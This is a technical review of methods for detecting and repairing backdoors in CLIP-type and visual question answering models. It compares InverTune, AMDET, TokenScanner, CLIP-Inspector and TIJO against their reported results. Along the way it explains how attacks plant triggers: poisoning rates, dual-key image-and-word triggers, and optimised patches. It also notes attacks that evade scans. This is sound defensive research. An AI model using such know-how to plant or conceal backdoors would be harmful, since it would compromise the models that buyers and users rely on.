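In one experiment, triggered images had a similarity of 0.23 to 0.25 with the target text, "mushroom", and mostly 0.08 to 0.14 with the text for their own label. Perturbed images showed almost the same pattern, with 0.21 to 0.22 for "mushroom". But the perturbed and triggered images formed separate clusters in the image space, so the perturbation is not a copy of the trigger, even though both make images similar to the same text.

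Even a working backdoor brings images to a similarity of only about 0.25 with the target text, whereas SEER reaches 0.95 or more with its target vector. That vector has probably moved well away from the text vectors and towards the stamped images, so the ranked words label a point that no actual text occupies.

### How well InverTune identifies and reconstructs

Sun and colleagues planted the target "mushroom" with six attacks. The table shows the percentage-point gain in each label's share of predictions under the perturbation, for both the original and reconstructed triggers.

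| Attack | Gain for "mushroom" | Largest gain for another label | ASR, original trigger | ASR, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (noise patch) | 39.93 | 23.28 (echidna) | 87.73% | 83.73% |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 61.06 | 4.76 (doormat) | 96.35% | 90.21% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 37.40 | 17.59 (agaric) | 82.57% | 76.38% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 26.38 | 25.99 (agaric) | 96.18% | 90.81% |
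| BadEncoder (white patch) | 4.20 | 0.58 (pillow) | 80.13% | 75.58% |
| BadCLIP (optimised patch) | 97.23 | 2.13 (agaric) | 98.36% | 89.72% |

The target ranked first every time, but its margin varied widely. For BadEncoder, only 4% of the predictions moved to "mushroom". For WaNet, the target led "agaric" by 192 images out of 50,000, but an agaric is a kind of mushroom, so choosing "agaric" instead would have done little harm.

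To test how much a wrong target label matters, Sun and colleagues ran the rest of their method on a BadCLIP model with deliberately wrong labels. After repair, the attack's success rate was 0.49% with the correct label, 0.97% with "agaric", 49.38% with "maillot" (a swimsuit) and 78.88% with "bee". An approximate label is enough if it is close in meaning to the correct one.

This matters because InverTune picks the target text from a list, the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Sun and colleagues argue that a target outside the list will usually be close in meaning to a label on it. That is plausible for animals and household objects, but no ImageNet label seems close to "enthusiastic" or "%", which Zhu and colleagues used as targets. Comparing the perturbed images with a longer list of texts should take little extra computation, because the perturbation need not change, but a longer list would still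 not contain every possible sentence.

After choosing a target, InverTune optimises a mask and a pattern with four goals. The stamped image should match the target text better than any other label's text, its vector should stay near the clean image's vector, it should look like the clean image, and the mask should be small. For the patch attacks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the lower right corner, where the real patch was. For the other attacks, it was an irregular shape that worked nearly as well as the original trigger.

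The search is sensitive to how these goals are weighted, although Sun and colleagues describe its sensitivity as low. In their measurements, multiplying the weight on mask size by ten cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate from 90.21% to 10.02% for Blended and from 76.38% to 0.05% for SIG. Both triggers cover the whole image, so a strong preference for small masks makes them harder to find. A buyer who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect can't tune the weight to suit it.

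The repair stage fine-tunes only the neurons that react most to the reconstructed trigger, so that images with and without the trigger produce similar activity in them. On the BadCLIP model, this repair lowered accuracy on clean images from 58.32% to 55.25%.

The procedure takes about two hours on an Nvidia RTX 4090 and uses 50,000 ImageNet images, ten times as many as SEER needs. In a small test, it handled several backdoors better. When a model had two, with the targets "mushroom" and "lemon", those two labels gained the most.

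### Using InverTune as a detector

InverTune assumes that the model has a backdoor and always returns some label, so getting a label doesn't show that a model is backdoored. Sun and colleagues ran it on one clean CLIP model. The label changed from "wool" to "desktop computer" between runs, and the reconstructed triggers succeeded on only 0.06% and 0.17% of images, compared with at least 75.58% on the backdoored models.

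A buyer could therefore repeat the procedure and check whether it keeps returning the same label and whether the reconstructed trigger works. The gap is wide enough to make this test attractive. But one clean model isn't enough to tell how often a clean model would favour one label by chance, and Sun and colleagues suggest the contrast only as a lead for future detection work.

InverTune can miss weak backdoors. It failed to identify the target when the attacker poisoned 0.01% of the data, about 50 images, but that backdoor worked only 1.30% of the time, so the failure is not very worrying. When the attacker poisoned 0.05% of the data, the backdoor worked 65.53% of the time, and the repair reduced that success rate to 0.05%.

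Sun and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew every detail of the method and trained the model to resist the reconstruction. Against the stronger of these attacks, the reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 63.51%, but InverTune still identified the right target. But these attackers mainly aimed at the reconstruction stage. An attacker who instead tried to stop universal perturbations from drifting towards the target would be a harder test of the identification stage.

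### Patches and image-wide triggers need different searches

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing repair method in *GARD*, found that InverTune can identify the wrong target when the trigger is spread over the whole image, and that the repair then largely fails. They attribute this to a localised perturbation that matches such triggers poorly. But Sun and colleagues had identified the target correctly for Blended, SIG and WaNet, so the shape of the trigger can't be the full explanation, though it does seem to matter a good deal.

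Wang, Cai and colleagues compared two kinds of search on two backdoored CLIP encoders, both with the target "mushroom". One encoder had a BadVision backdoor, triggered by a faint pattern across the image. The other had a BadCLIP backdoor, triggered by a 16×16 patch in the bottom right corner. For each of 256 images, they searched without labels for the change that would move the image's vector furthest from its original position. One search used a faint change to all the pixels, and the other used a 32×32 patch in the centre.

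On the BadVision encoder, optimising the faint change raised the probability of "mushroom" by 30.61 percentage points, while optimising the patch raised it by 0.03 points. On the BadCLIP encoder, the patch raised it by 3.43 points and the faint change by 0.11. "Mushroom" gained more than any of the other 999 labels when the search used the same kind of trigger as the attack, but ranked 218th for BadVision and 147th for BadCLIP when it used the other kind. The patch search worked on BadCLIP even though its patch had four times the area of the real trigger and was in a different part of the image.

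A scan should therefore run both searches. The faint search also exposed BadVision's target without any knowledge of the trigger, which is encouraging because DECREE's test misses BadVision. But the search is not yet a detector. Some label will always gain the most, and the comparison included no clean encoder, so nobody can yet say how large a gain should count as suspicious.

### When the buyer knows the labels

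Sometimes the buyer has a finite list of possible target texts. For example, a company that orders a CLIP classifier for 50 animal species knows all 50 labels, so trying them one by one is practical. *CLIP-Inspector* does this for classifiers in which a small extra network generates part of the text prompt for each image.

In this case, the attacker trains only the small network. The trigger hardly moves the image's vector, but it changes the network's output, which shifts the text vectors so that the attacker's label best matches the image. Methods that search for clusters of images containing the trigger find almost nothing, because the image vectors stay spread out.

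For each label, *CLIP-Inspector* searches for a faint change to the whole image, at most 4 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, that makes the label score higher than every other label. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled photographs of unrelated subjects. When the label is a planted target, the search succeeds easily and on most images. The scan flags a model if one label's combined score is more than two standard deviations above the average for that model's labels.

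The scan classified 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUC of 0.973. Neural Cleanse, adapted to the same models, had an AUC of 0.495. Only ten of the 50 models were clean, and the scan wrongly flagged one of them as backdoored. The other two errors were missed backdoors. All three errors came from datasets with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as aircraft variants, where the classifier was weak.

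The method also recognised backdoors in the image encoder in a small check with three trigger patterns. Scanning 50 labels took less than an hour on an Nvidia A100 GPU. At that rate, 1,000 labels would take up to 20 hours, and CLIP's full vocabulary about 40 days. In the main tests, the candidates always included the attacker's target. A buyer can count on this only when the model has to choose from labels the buyer supplied.

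## Inspecting the text encoder

SEER identifies a backdoor's target by looking up nearby words in the text encoder, so it works only if the attacker has not modified that encoder. An attacker can also use a word or string of characters in the prompt as the trigger, which makes the text encoder return the target's vector. As with the vision encoder, a scan is worth running only if the weights differ from the official release, which they will if the seller has fine-tuned the encoder.

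### Why words are harder to search for than pixels

Trigger inversion works on images because a pixel can change by a small amount, and the gradient shows which change helps. Text cannot be changed gradually because a prompt consists of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and no token is partway between "cat" and "car".

Trying every combination of tokens is feasible only for the shortest triggers. CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 entries allows 2.4 billion triggers of two tokens, about $10^{14}$ of three tokens and about $10^{70}$ of fifteen. The defender also doesn't know how long the trigger is.

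One workaround is to give every word a probability of belonging to the trigger and adjust the probabilities using gradients. PICCOLO, a scanner for text classifiers, does this. But *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng et al., 2023) reports that PICCOLO barely converged on backdoors that tie the trigger to an output vector instead of a class label, as backdoors in CLIP's text encoder do.

One method inserts freely adjustable vectors among the word embeddings instead of searching for trigger words. It looks for vectors that push a sentence's output far from its normal value and make the outputs of different sentences nearly identical. It correctly identified whether a model had a backdoor for 92.8% of 960 language models, half of which were clean. The search often got stuck, so the method restarts it from many different points. On a large model with one planted output vector, it converged about once in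 20 attempts.

AMDET, the scan that Wang, Zhang and colleagues built for CLIP-type text encoders, uses a similar idea with a single vector $v$. It places $v$ right after the start token, a marker that opens every prompt, so "A human portrait" becomes start token, $v$, "A", "human", "portrait". The vector is the same size as a word embedding but need not match any word, so gradient descent can move it anywhere.

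Using one vector also avoids having to guess the trigger's length, provided that $v$ alone can reproduce the effect of a longer trigger. It apparently can, since on CLIP models with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens, AMDET found more than 90% of the backdoors at every length.

### How a trigger makes the tokens alike

DECREE looks for a stamp that makes *different images* produce similar vectors. AMDET looks at similarity *within one prompt*. A text encoder computes a vector for each token, and for a prompt with token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$ the average similarity is

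$$\text{Sim} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

Wang and colleagues measured this on 375 normal and 375 triggered prompts for each of three models: CLIP, LongCLIP (a version for longer texts) and SigLIP (a contrastive model trained with a different loss function). Triggered prompts typically scored around 0.8, clearly higher than normal ones, an effect the researchers call feature assimilation. *T2IShield* (2024) had described a related pattern in text-to-image generators, where a trigger makes the attention maps of all the words in a prompt look alike.

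Token vectors seem to become similar because the trigger changes the encoder's attention. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of information from the tokens it can attend to. In a normal prompt, most of the weight falls on the start token. In the prompt "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" is the trigger, a backdoored encoder puts most of the weight on "zzzz" instead. The tokens "man" and "glasses" then both take in mainly the trigger's information and end up with similar vectors. When Wang and colleagues followed an encoder through backdoor training, the attention shift and the rise in similarity happened at almost the same time.

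Normal prompts also have concentrated attention, so that alone can't explain the higher similarity. The paper's proof therefore assumes that the start token contributes only a small vector, so the other words still matter, whereas the trigger contributes a vector about as large as any other word's. It also assumes that attention is more concentrated on the trigger than it normally is on the start token. The higher similarity follows quite directly from these two assumptions. They are plausible, but the measurements on real prompts are better evidence than the proof.

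### The search and its three conditions

The search needs a clean reference model, usually the official release. Let $f$ be the suspect encoder, $f_0$ the reference, $P$ a clean prompt and $\hat P$ the same prompt with $v$ inserted. AMDET adjusts $v$ to minimise

$$L(v) = L_{\text{assim}} + \lambda L_{\text{dev}} + \gamma L_{\text{ref}}$$

where the three losses, summed over the prompts, are

$$L_{\text{assim}} = -\sum_{P}\sum_{i,j}\cos\big(f(\hat P)_i,\,f(\hat P)_j\big)$$

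$$L_{\text{dev}} = \sum_{P}\cos\big(f(P),\,f(\hat P)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{P}\cos\big(f(\hat P),\,f_0(\hat P)\big)$$

The assimilation loss falls as the token vectors within a prompt become more alike. The deviation loss falls as $v$ moves the encoder's output away from its output for the unmodified prompt. The reference loss falls as the suspect model's output moves away from the reference model's output for the same input. A backdoor planted during fine-tuning should affect only the suspect model, so the reference loss steers the search towards inputs for which the two models' outputs differ.

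The search uses 4,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts for image generators, and goes through them at most twice. The paper gives the weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another, so anyone reproducing the search should check the released code for their values.

As the search runs, AMDET tries the current $v$ on a separate set of test prompts. It declares the encoder backdoored as soon as three conditions hold together:

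- On at least 99% of the test prompts, the average similarity between tokens is above 0.8.
- On at least 95% of them, the output with $v$ has a negative cosine similarity to the output without it.
- Around $v$, at least 80% of the curvature values of the loss surface are positive.

If the search ends without meeting all three, the verdict is "clean".

The reference model, which is the official encoder, affects the verdict only indirectly. Its loss term helps steer the search and shape the loss surface in the third condition, but no condition requires the suspect and the reference to respond differently to $v$. A vector that disrupts both equally could therefore still lead to a positive verdict. It would be easy to run $v$ through the reference as well and compare the two responses.

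### Natural triggers in OpenAI's CLIP

The curvature condition is needed because clean encoders can meet the other two conditions. When Wang and colleagues ran the inversion on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder, they found a vector that behaved much like a planted trigger. They loaded the vector into a text-to-image generator, which then produced nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt.

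If OpenAI's release is clean, as researchers in this field generally assume, this is a natural trigger. Wang and colleagues compare it to a universal adversarial perturbation, the kind of change that InverTune searches for. The DECREE experiments found comparable stamps in clean image encoders, and models that answer questions about images have them too. A natural trigger is mostly a problem for detectors, because the vector need not correspond to any word and a user may have no way to type it into a prompt.

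DECREE separates natural triggers from planted ones by the size of the stamp. AMDET has no stamp to measure, since $v$ always takes up one token position, so it examines how the loss changes near $v$:

1. It chooses two perpendicular directions in embedding space. The first is the direction in which the loss falls fastest.
2. It moves $v$ by various amounts along both directions and records the loss at each point, which gives a surface over a plane.
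3. At each point inside the plane, it uses the neighbouring values to estimate the Hessian, here a 2×2 matrix of second derivatives.
4. It computes the two eigenvalues of each matrix, which are the surface's curvatures in its two main directions. A positive eigenvalue means that the surface curves upwards.
5. It counts the share of all these eigenvalues that are positive.

Both eigenvalues are positive at the bottom of a bowl, while one is positive and the other negative at a saddle point. In the paper's examples, the loss formed a smooth, symmetric bowl around a planted trigger but was lopsided and irregular around a natural one.

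Wang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the attacker's training made the planted trigger a true minimum, whereas the search found the natural one by chance. It isn't obvious why that should hold, so the filter has to be judged by its results. The same search finds both vectors by minimising the same loss, so either could end up in a minimum, and the attacker trained the encoder's weights, not $v$.

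The method was partly successful. On CLIP, requiring 60% positive eigenvalues gave 100% recall and 63.43% precision. Raising the requirement to 80% increased precision to 75.65% but lowered recall to 97.33%. At 90%, precision was still only 78.41%, and recall had dropped to 90.11%. (The paper's text reverses this trade-off, but its figures are clear.) Precision stayed limited because many natural triggers evidently also have mostly positive eigenvalues.

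### Results on 3,600 encoders

The main test used 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 clean ones. The backdoored set had 20 encoders for each combination of three architectures, two attack types and 15 trigger lengths. The trigger makes the encoder produce the vector of a target text in a text-on-text attack, and the vector of a target image in a text-on-pair attack. The clean encoders were fine-tuned normally on captions from the COCO image collection.

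| Architecture | Attack type | Precision | Recall | F1 | Match with real trigger | Seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | text-on-text | 87.30% | 91.67% | 89.43% | 86.00% | 377 |
| CLIP | text-on-pair | 87.74% | 90.67% | 89.18% | 88.43% | 336 |
| LongCLIP | text-on-text | 88.29% | 98.00% | 92.89% | 83.28% | 221 |
| LongCLIP | text-on-pair | 87.88% | 94.65% | 91.14% | 83.07% | 293 |
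| SigLIP | text-on-text | 100% | 79.67% | 88.68% | 50.63% | 386 |
| SigLIP | text-on-pair | 100% | 78.66% | 88.06% | 49.44% | 333 |

The "match" column gives the cosine similarity between the encoder's output with the recovered vector and its output with the attacker's real trigger. The average F1 was 89.90%, and a scan took an average of 336 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 4090.

The F1 values are similar, but the errors differ. If each row contains as many clean encoders as backdoored ones, AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP and LongCLIP encoders. It flagged no clean SigLIP encoder but missed about a fifth of the backdoored ones. Positive results are therefore more reliable for SigLIP, and negative results for LongCLIP. Wang and colleagues suspect that SigLIP's loss function spreads its vectors out more, which would make the backdoor harder to recover. A later section works out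 how much a 13% false alarm rate matters, which depends on how common backdoors are.

All the clean encoders were fine-tuned on the same kind of everyday captions. A seller might instead train on radiology reports or on another language, which would probably move the encoder further from the official release. Nobody has shown how often AMDET would flag an encoder like that. The experiments also don't compare AMDET with any other detector on the same encoders, so they don't show how much it improves on a simpler scan.

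### What happens when parts of the method are missing

Wang and colleagues removed one loss at a time and repeated the scan on CLIP.

| Losses used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 75.65% | 97.33% |
| without the reference loss | not meaningful | 0% |
| without the assimilation loss | 65.43% | 48.57% |
| without the deviation loss | 55.76% | 100% |

Without the reference model, AMDET detected no backdoors, possibly because the search then settles on natural triggers, which the curvature filter rejects. A buyer therefore needs a trusted model of the same family to use AMDET. Such a model is easy to get for a fine-tuned CLIP, but not for an encoder that the seller trained from scratch.

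The first row describes the complete method on CLIP, but its precision is about 76%, compared with about 87% in the main test. Its recall is higher, but a different threshold does not seem to account for the difference. Even with the strictest curvature threshold, the ablation reached only 78.41% precision at 90.11% recall, while the main test had 87.30% at 91.67%. The paper does not explain the gap. Until someone repeats the test, it seems prudent to expect that between an eighth and a quarter of the CLIP encoders flagged in a half-clean collection will be false alarms.

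The choice of prompts made less difference. Recall stayed above 92% whether the 4,000 prompts came from DiffusionDB, COCO or ChatGPT, so a buyer doesn't need the seller's data. The match with the real trigger was 89.03% with DiffusionDB and around 70% with the other two, perhaps because DiffusionDB's prompts are longer and more detailed. In models with up to five separate one-token triggers, recall was about 80%, well below its level in the other CLIP tests, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to the number of triggers.

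They also simulated an attacker who knows how AMDET works and trains the backdoor to avoid feature assimilation. Recall was at least 96% at every strength of this countermeasure they tried, with 75 backdoored models for each, and the backdoors still worked at least 97.5% of the time. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how much the countermeasure reduced assimilation, so the high recall could mean that assimilation is hard to suppress, or only that this attempt did little to suppress it. The test also doesn't cover attackers who target other parts of the scan.

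### Triggers that change only part of the meaning

AMDET is for fixed, universal triggers, where the attacker always uses the same string and it overrides any prompt that contains it. Feature assimilation depends on this, since the tokens' features become alike only when the trigger outweighs the other words.

Some backdoors are more selective. In the EvilEdit attack, the phrase "beautiful cat" makes a text-to-image generator draw a zebra, but the rest of the prompt keeps its meaning, so a prompt for a beautiful cat walking among people produces a zebra walking among people. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared the attention maps of four backdoored generators. With two universal backdoors, the maps for all the words looked alike. With EvilEdit and another class-specific attack, the maps looked much like those of a clean prompt, except that the trigger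 was linked to the wrong object.

Xu and colleagues studied the part of the generator that reads the encoder's output, while AMDET inspects the encoder itself, so this evidence is indirect. The same reasoning should still apply. A trigger that changes one noun shouldn't make the other tokens alike, so AMDET would probably miss it. AMDET's tests included no such attacks, so its recall figures don't measure how well it detects them.

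A backdoor can also change the text vectors without altering the text encoder, as in the prompt-tuned classifiers that *CLIP-Inspector* examines. Scanning only the encoder would correctly find no backdoor in it, but the classifier would still be unsafe.

### Getting from a vector back to words

When AMDET reports a backdoor, it also returns a vector $v$. The buyer cannot read the attacker's trigger text from $v$, which may lie far from every word in the vocabulary and may stand in for a whole phrase. The buyer can learn more about the target, because inserting $v$ makes the encoder's output resemble its output for the real trigger, and a text-to-image generator can turn that output into a picture. In the paper's examples, these pictures showed the same subject as the ones the real trigger produced.

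Wei and colleagues use recovered outputs to block attacks even when the trigger words remain unknown. Their method monitors the deployed language model, flags any output that closely matches a recovered one, and then deletes words from the input until the match disappears. In most of their tests, this cut the attack success rate to below 1%. The method would be awkward to apply to CLIP. The planted outputs in their language models were unusual vectors that ordinary sentences rarely produce, but a CLIP backdoor may target the vector for "cat", so a harmless prompt about cats would also be flagged.

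A method published in September 2026 does return words. Boliang Liu and Jing Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, who are not the Liu and Zhang behind BadVision, scan LoRA adapters for text-to-image generators. They avoid the $V^k$ problem by scoring tokens one at a time. For a LoRA that modifies the text encoder, the score of token $w$ is based on

$$\lVert h_A(w) - h_b(w)\rVert_2$$

where $h_b(w)$ is the official encoder's vector for the token in a short template such as "a photo of …", and $h_A(w)$ is the vector after the LoRA has been added. The trigger appears again and again in the attacker's training data, so training should move its vector further than those of unrelated words. The highest score in the vocabulary becomes the score of the whole LoRA. The scan flags the LoRA if that score falls in the top tenth of the scores of known clean ones.

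This works for longer triggers because their pieces also get high scores. Most of the pieces, and many words with similar vectors, could activate the backdoor without the full trigger.

The test included 240 backdoored LoRAs that changed only the text encoder. Their triggers were characters that look like ordinary letters, such as a Cyrillic "o". TokenScanner flagged all 240 and ranked a trigger token first for each. Across all 840 backdoored LoRAs, most of which altered the image generator, it detected 96.55% and placed a trigger token among its top five candidates in 99.40% of cases. It also flagged 10.95% of 840 clean LoRAs, close to the 10% expected from a top-tenth threshold. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 5.24% but also lowered detection to 84.29%.

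The scan takes 3.4 seconds once the models are loaded, compared with several minutes for AMDET, but it needs a collection of clean LoRAs for comparison. Few public LoRAs change only the text encoder, so the reference set included 60 that the researchers trained themselves. This makes the false alarm rate for text-encoder-only LoRAs less certain than the overall rate. The signal also weakens when the trigger appears in a smaller share of the training prompts.

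Scoring the tokens requires only the two encoders, so the same comparison should be possible for a fully fine-tuned CLIP text encoder. Fine-tuning on medical text without a backdoor would also move the vectors of many medical terms, so a high rank alone would not show that a term is a trigger. To test a candidate word, a buyer can add it to a few dozen unrelated prompts and check whether the encoder then returns nearly the same vector for all of them.

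## Reconstructing image and text triggers jointly when answers are fixed

DECREE and SEER look for a trigger in the image, and AMDET looks for one in the prompt. An attacker can also split the trigger between the two, so that the backdoor activates only when a certain patch is in the image and a certain word is in the question. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) introduced this dual-key backdoor in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*. In their main example, the patch is in the centre of the image, the question starts with "consider", and the target answer is "wallet". If only one trigger is present, the model should answer correctly.

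Splitting the trigger between image and text makes the backdoor harder to discover by accident. Someone might begin a question with "consider" by chance, and an image might happen to contain something like the patch, but both are very unlikely to occur together. A tester who finds only one half of the trigger sees nothing unusual.

The models in this research are older than LLaVA and treat visual question answering as classification, picking each answer from a fixed list rather than writing free text. The list is long (Walmer and colleagues chose their targets from outside the 1,000 most common answers), but a scan can still try each answer in turn, as Neural Cleanse does with labels.

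### How the attacker makes both triggers necessary

These models work in two stages. An object detector finds the 36 most prominent boxes in the image and produces a feature vector for each. A second network, here called the answering network, combines those vectors with the question and picks an answer. Walmer and colleagues assume that the detector comes from a trusted source and stays frozen, so the attacker can train only the answering network.

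The word trigger is easier to learn than the image patch because a word is always the same token, whereas the detector may distort the patch or put no box around it. When Walmer and colleagues trained only on poisoned examples with both triggers, the answering network ignored the patch, and the word alone activated the backdoor at least 98% of the time.

They fixed this by dividing the poisoned examples into three equal groups. The first group has both triggers and the target answer. The second has only the patch and the third only the word, both with the correct answer, so that the network learns to ignore either trigger on its own. In networks trained this way with a plain magenta patch, the word alone activated the backdoor on 22.7% of questions.

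Walmer and colleagues reduced this much further by adjusting the patch's pixels until the detector reported a particular object with a particular attribute, in the best case purple flowers. This gives the answering network a clear visual signal even though the detector never saw the patch in training. The backdoor then activated on 98.3% of inputs with both triggers and 1.1% of those with only the word, and the attacker had to poison just 1% of the training data.

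To help others develop defences, Walmer and colleagues released TrojVQA, a collection of 840 models covering ten answering networks and four detectors. Of these, 240 are clean, 240 have dual-key backdoors, and 360 have an ordinary backdoor triggered by a word, a plain patch or an optimised patch. The 240 dual-key models cover only 24 combinations of triggers and target, because all ten networks were trained on each of 24 poisoned datasets.

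### Why searching one modality at a time fails

Suppose a scan leaves the questions unchanged and looks for a patch that makes the model answer "wallet". The attacker trained the network to answer correctly when the patch appears without the trigger word, so even the attacker's exact patch scores badly. In Walmer and colleagues' tests, the patch alone activated the backdoor on fewer than 0.3% of images. Following gradients towards a lower loss therefore wouldn't steer the search towards that patch. Searching for the word alone has the same problem, although the word activates the backdoor by itself more often when the patch is a plain colour.

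Searching for the image and text triggers separately and combining the results doesn't help either, because each search would first have to succeed on its own. The scan has to change the image and the question at the same time.

### How TIJO searches for both

Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, do this for the TrojVQA models. The name stands for trigger inversion using joint optimisation. For each candidate answer $y$, TIJO looks for a word $w$ and a feature vector $u$ that minimise

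$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y,\ f(w\oplus q_p,\ D(x_p)+u)\big)$$

Here $x_p$ and $q_p$ are a clean image and its question, $D$ is the detector, $f$ is the answering network, and $w\oplus q_p$ is the question with $w$ placed in front. In $D(x_p)+u$, the same vector $u$ is added to the features of all 36 boxes. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the network gives $y$ a high probability.

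The procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick an answer from the list as the suspected target. Start with an arbitrary word and a random vector $u$.
2. Put the word in front of every question, add $u$ to every box, and compute the average loss.
3. Adjust $u$ by gradient descent, which works because its entries are ordinary numbers.
4. Replace the word with the one that should lower the loss most, as estimated from the gradient.
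5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 15 times, and record the final loss.
6. Do the same for every other answer on the list, and keep the lowest loss.
7. Give that loss to a small classifier, which decides whether the model has a backdoor.

Step 4 gets around the problem that no token lies partway between two words. Let $e_w$ be the embedding of the current word and $g$ the gradient of the average loss with respect to that embedding. If the search replaced $w$ with another word $w'$, the loss would change by approximately

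$$(e_{w'}-e_w)^{\top}g$$

This first-order approximation treats the loss as linear around the current word. It takes one dot product per word, so the scan can rank the whole vocabulary without running the model for each entry. The estimate can be wrong because another word's embedding may be far away and the real loss surface is curved. The next round computes the loss and a fresh gradient with the new word, so the search may correct a bad choice.

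The word and the vector only ever have to work together. A change in $u$ can make a different word look promising in the next round, and that word can then be used to determine which way to move $u$.

The classifier in step 7 is a logistic regression trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. Sur and colleagues found that it was more accurate than a fixed threshold on the loss (85.6% against 81.6%), because the typical loss varies between types of answering network, but it still misclassified about one model in seven.

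### Searching in the detector's features

Sur and colleagues tried optimising the patch's pixels, as Neural Cleanse does, but could not get this to work together with the word search. The detector passes on only its highest-scoring boxes, and there may be no box around a half-finished patch. The patch then has no effect on the answer, so the gradient gives no useful direction. Even when they forced the detector to include a box around the patch, the features of a random patch carried too little information for the gradient to improve it. The word search also converges at a very different speed from the pixel optimisation.

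Adding $u$ directly to the box features skips the detector, so every change reaches the answering network. It also requires no assumption about the trigger's shape in the image. This could help with triggers spread over the whole image, on which InverTune's target search can fail. In *GARD*, Wang and colleagues replaced a BadCLIP patch with such a pattern, and InverTune identified the target as "screen" instead of "banana". However, TrojVQA contains only square patches, so TIJO's results don't show whether its feature search works better on such triggers.

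Another limitation of searching in features is that it can't find a backdoor inside the detector, because the search starts after the detector has run. Sur and colleagues rule that case out by assuming that the detector is clean.

Sur and colleagues also adapted TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse that optimises a mask and pattern over the whole image, to the same models. It reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on models with only an image trigger. This weakens the case against searching in pixels, because it shows that a pixel search can get useful gradients through the detector, at least when no word is involved. They did not report a joint search combining TABOR's image method with their own word search, which would have shown how much of TIJO's success depends on searching in feature space.

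### Getting an image patch back

A vector of box features means nothing to a person looking at it, so TIJO can try to turn $u$ into a visible patch afterwards. It first runs the detector on a clean image and notes the boxes and their features. It then stamps a trial patch in the centre of the image and computes the features for those same boxes. Reusing the boxes avoids the problem of the detector ignoring the patch. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels until the stamped image's features are close to the clean features plus $u$. In symbols, the patch $s$ minimises

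$$\sum_{b}\big\lVert D_b(x\oplus s)-(D_b(x)+u)\big\rVert^2$$

where $x\oplus s$ is the stamped image and the sum runs over boxes that overlap the patch.

For optimised triggers, some recovered patches resembled the attacker's, but they mostly didn't work. Sur and colleagues put them into clean images and measured how often the backdoor activated. On models with only an image trigger, the average activation rate was at most 6% for every type of answering network, whereas the vector $u$ worked on 91% to 100% of inputs.

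On dual-key models, where the test also added the recovered word, the best averages for patches were 24% and 27%. Both came from the smallest answering network, a light version of BUTD. These figures may overstate the patches' effect, because in Walmer and colleagues' experiments with that network, the word alone activated the backdoor on nearly 30% of questions when the image trigger was a plain patch.

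TIJO recovered trigger words more reliably than image patches. On models with only a text trigger, the text search recovered the attacker's exact word 95% of the time. The joint search did so in 75.6% of dual-key models. Some misses were close, such as "disease" for "diseases" or "horrifying" for "terrifying", while others were unrelated, such as "nasa" for "stool". A buyer who gets a positive result from TIJO can therefore probably learn the trigger word and the target answer, but not what the patch looks like.

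### Results on TrojVQA

Sur and colleagues compared TIJO with restricted versions that searched only the text or only the image features. They also tested Neural Cleanse, TABOR, a text trigger search called DBS, and weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in the answering network's final layer without running the model. The table shows the AUC for each method.

| Scan | Word only | Plain patch only | Optimised patch only | Dual-key, plain patch | Dual-key, optimised patch | Dual-key, all |
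|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| DBS | 0.89 | – | – | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Neural Cleanse | – | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TABOR | – | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| TIJO, text only | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| TIJO, vision only | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| TIJO, joint | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

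The problem is clearest with TABOR, which separates clean and backdoored models almost perfectly when the trigger is a patch but does no better than chance when the attacker adds a word. The joint search reaches 0.92 on all dual-key models and loses little on models with a single trigger, so a buyer who doesn't know which kind to expect could run only this search.

The vision-only search does somewhat better than chance on dual-key models. Sur and colleagues trace this to some of the answering networks, including both sizes of the MCAN and NAS designs. In these networks, the image search reaches a lower loss on backdoored models, although it doesn't fully converge. The text-only search shows no such advantage, even with plain patches, where the word alone often activates the backdoor. If a word works on a quarter of questions, the average loss over the rest is still high.

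Optimised patches were harder to detect than plain ones, with an AUC of 0.86. Their results also varied more across cross-validation runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10 against 0.03. Optimised patches make the strongest backdoors, so the overall AUC of 0.92 probably slightly overstates how well detection would work against a competent attacker.

TIJO's settings also made the search easier, because it looked for a single word at the start of the question, where Walmer and colleagues had put theirs. Sur and colleagues left attacks designed to evade the scan for future work. Such attacks exist for simpler models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a US intelligence research programme that helped fund this work, describes one called GRASP. It changes how the model responds to inputs close to the triggered ones,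 so that a gradient-based search fails to find the trigger while the backdoor keeps working.

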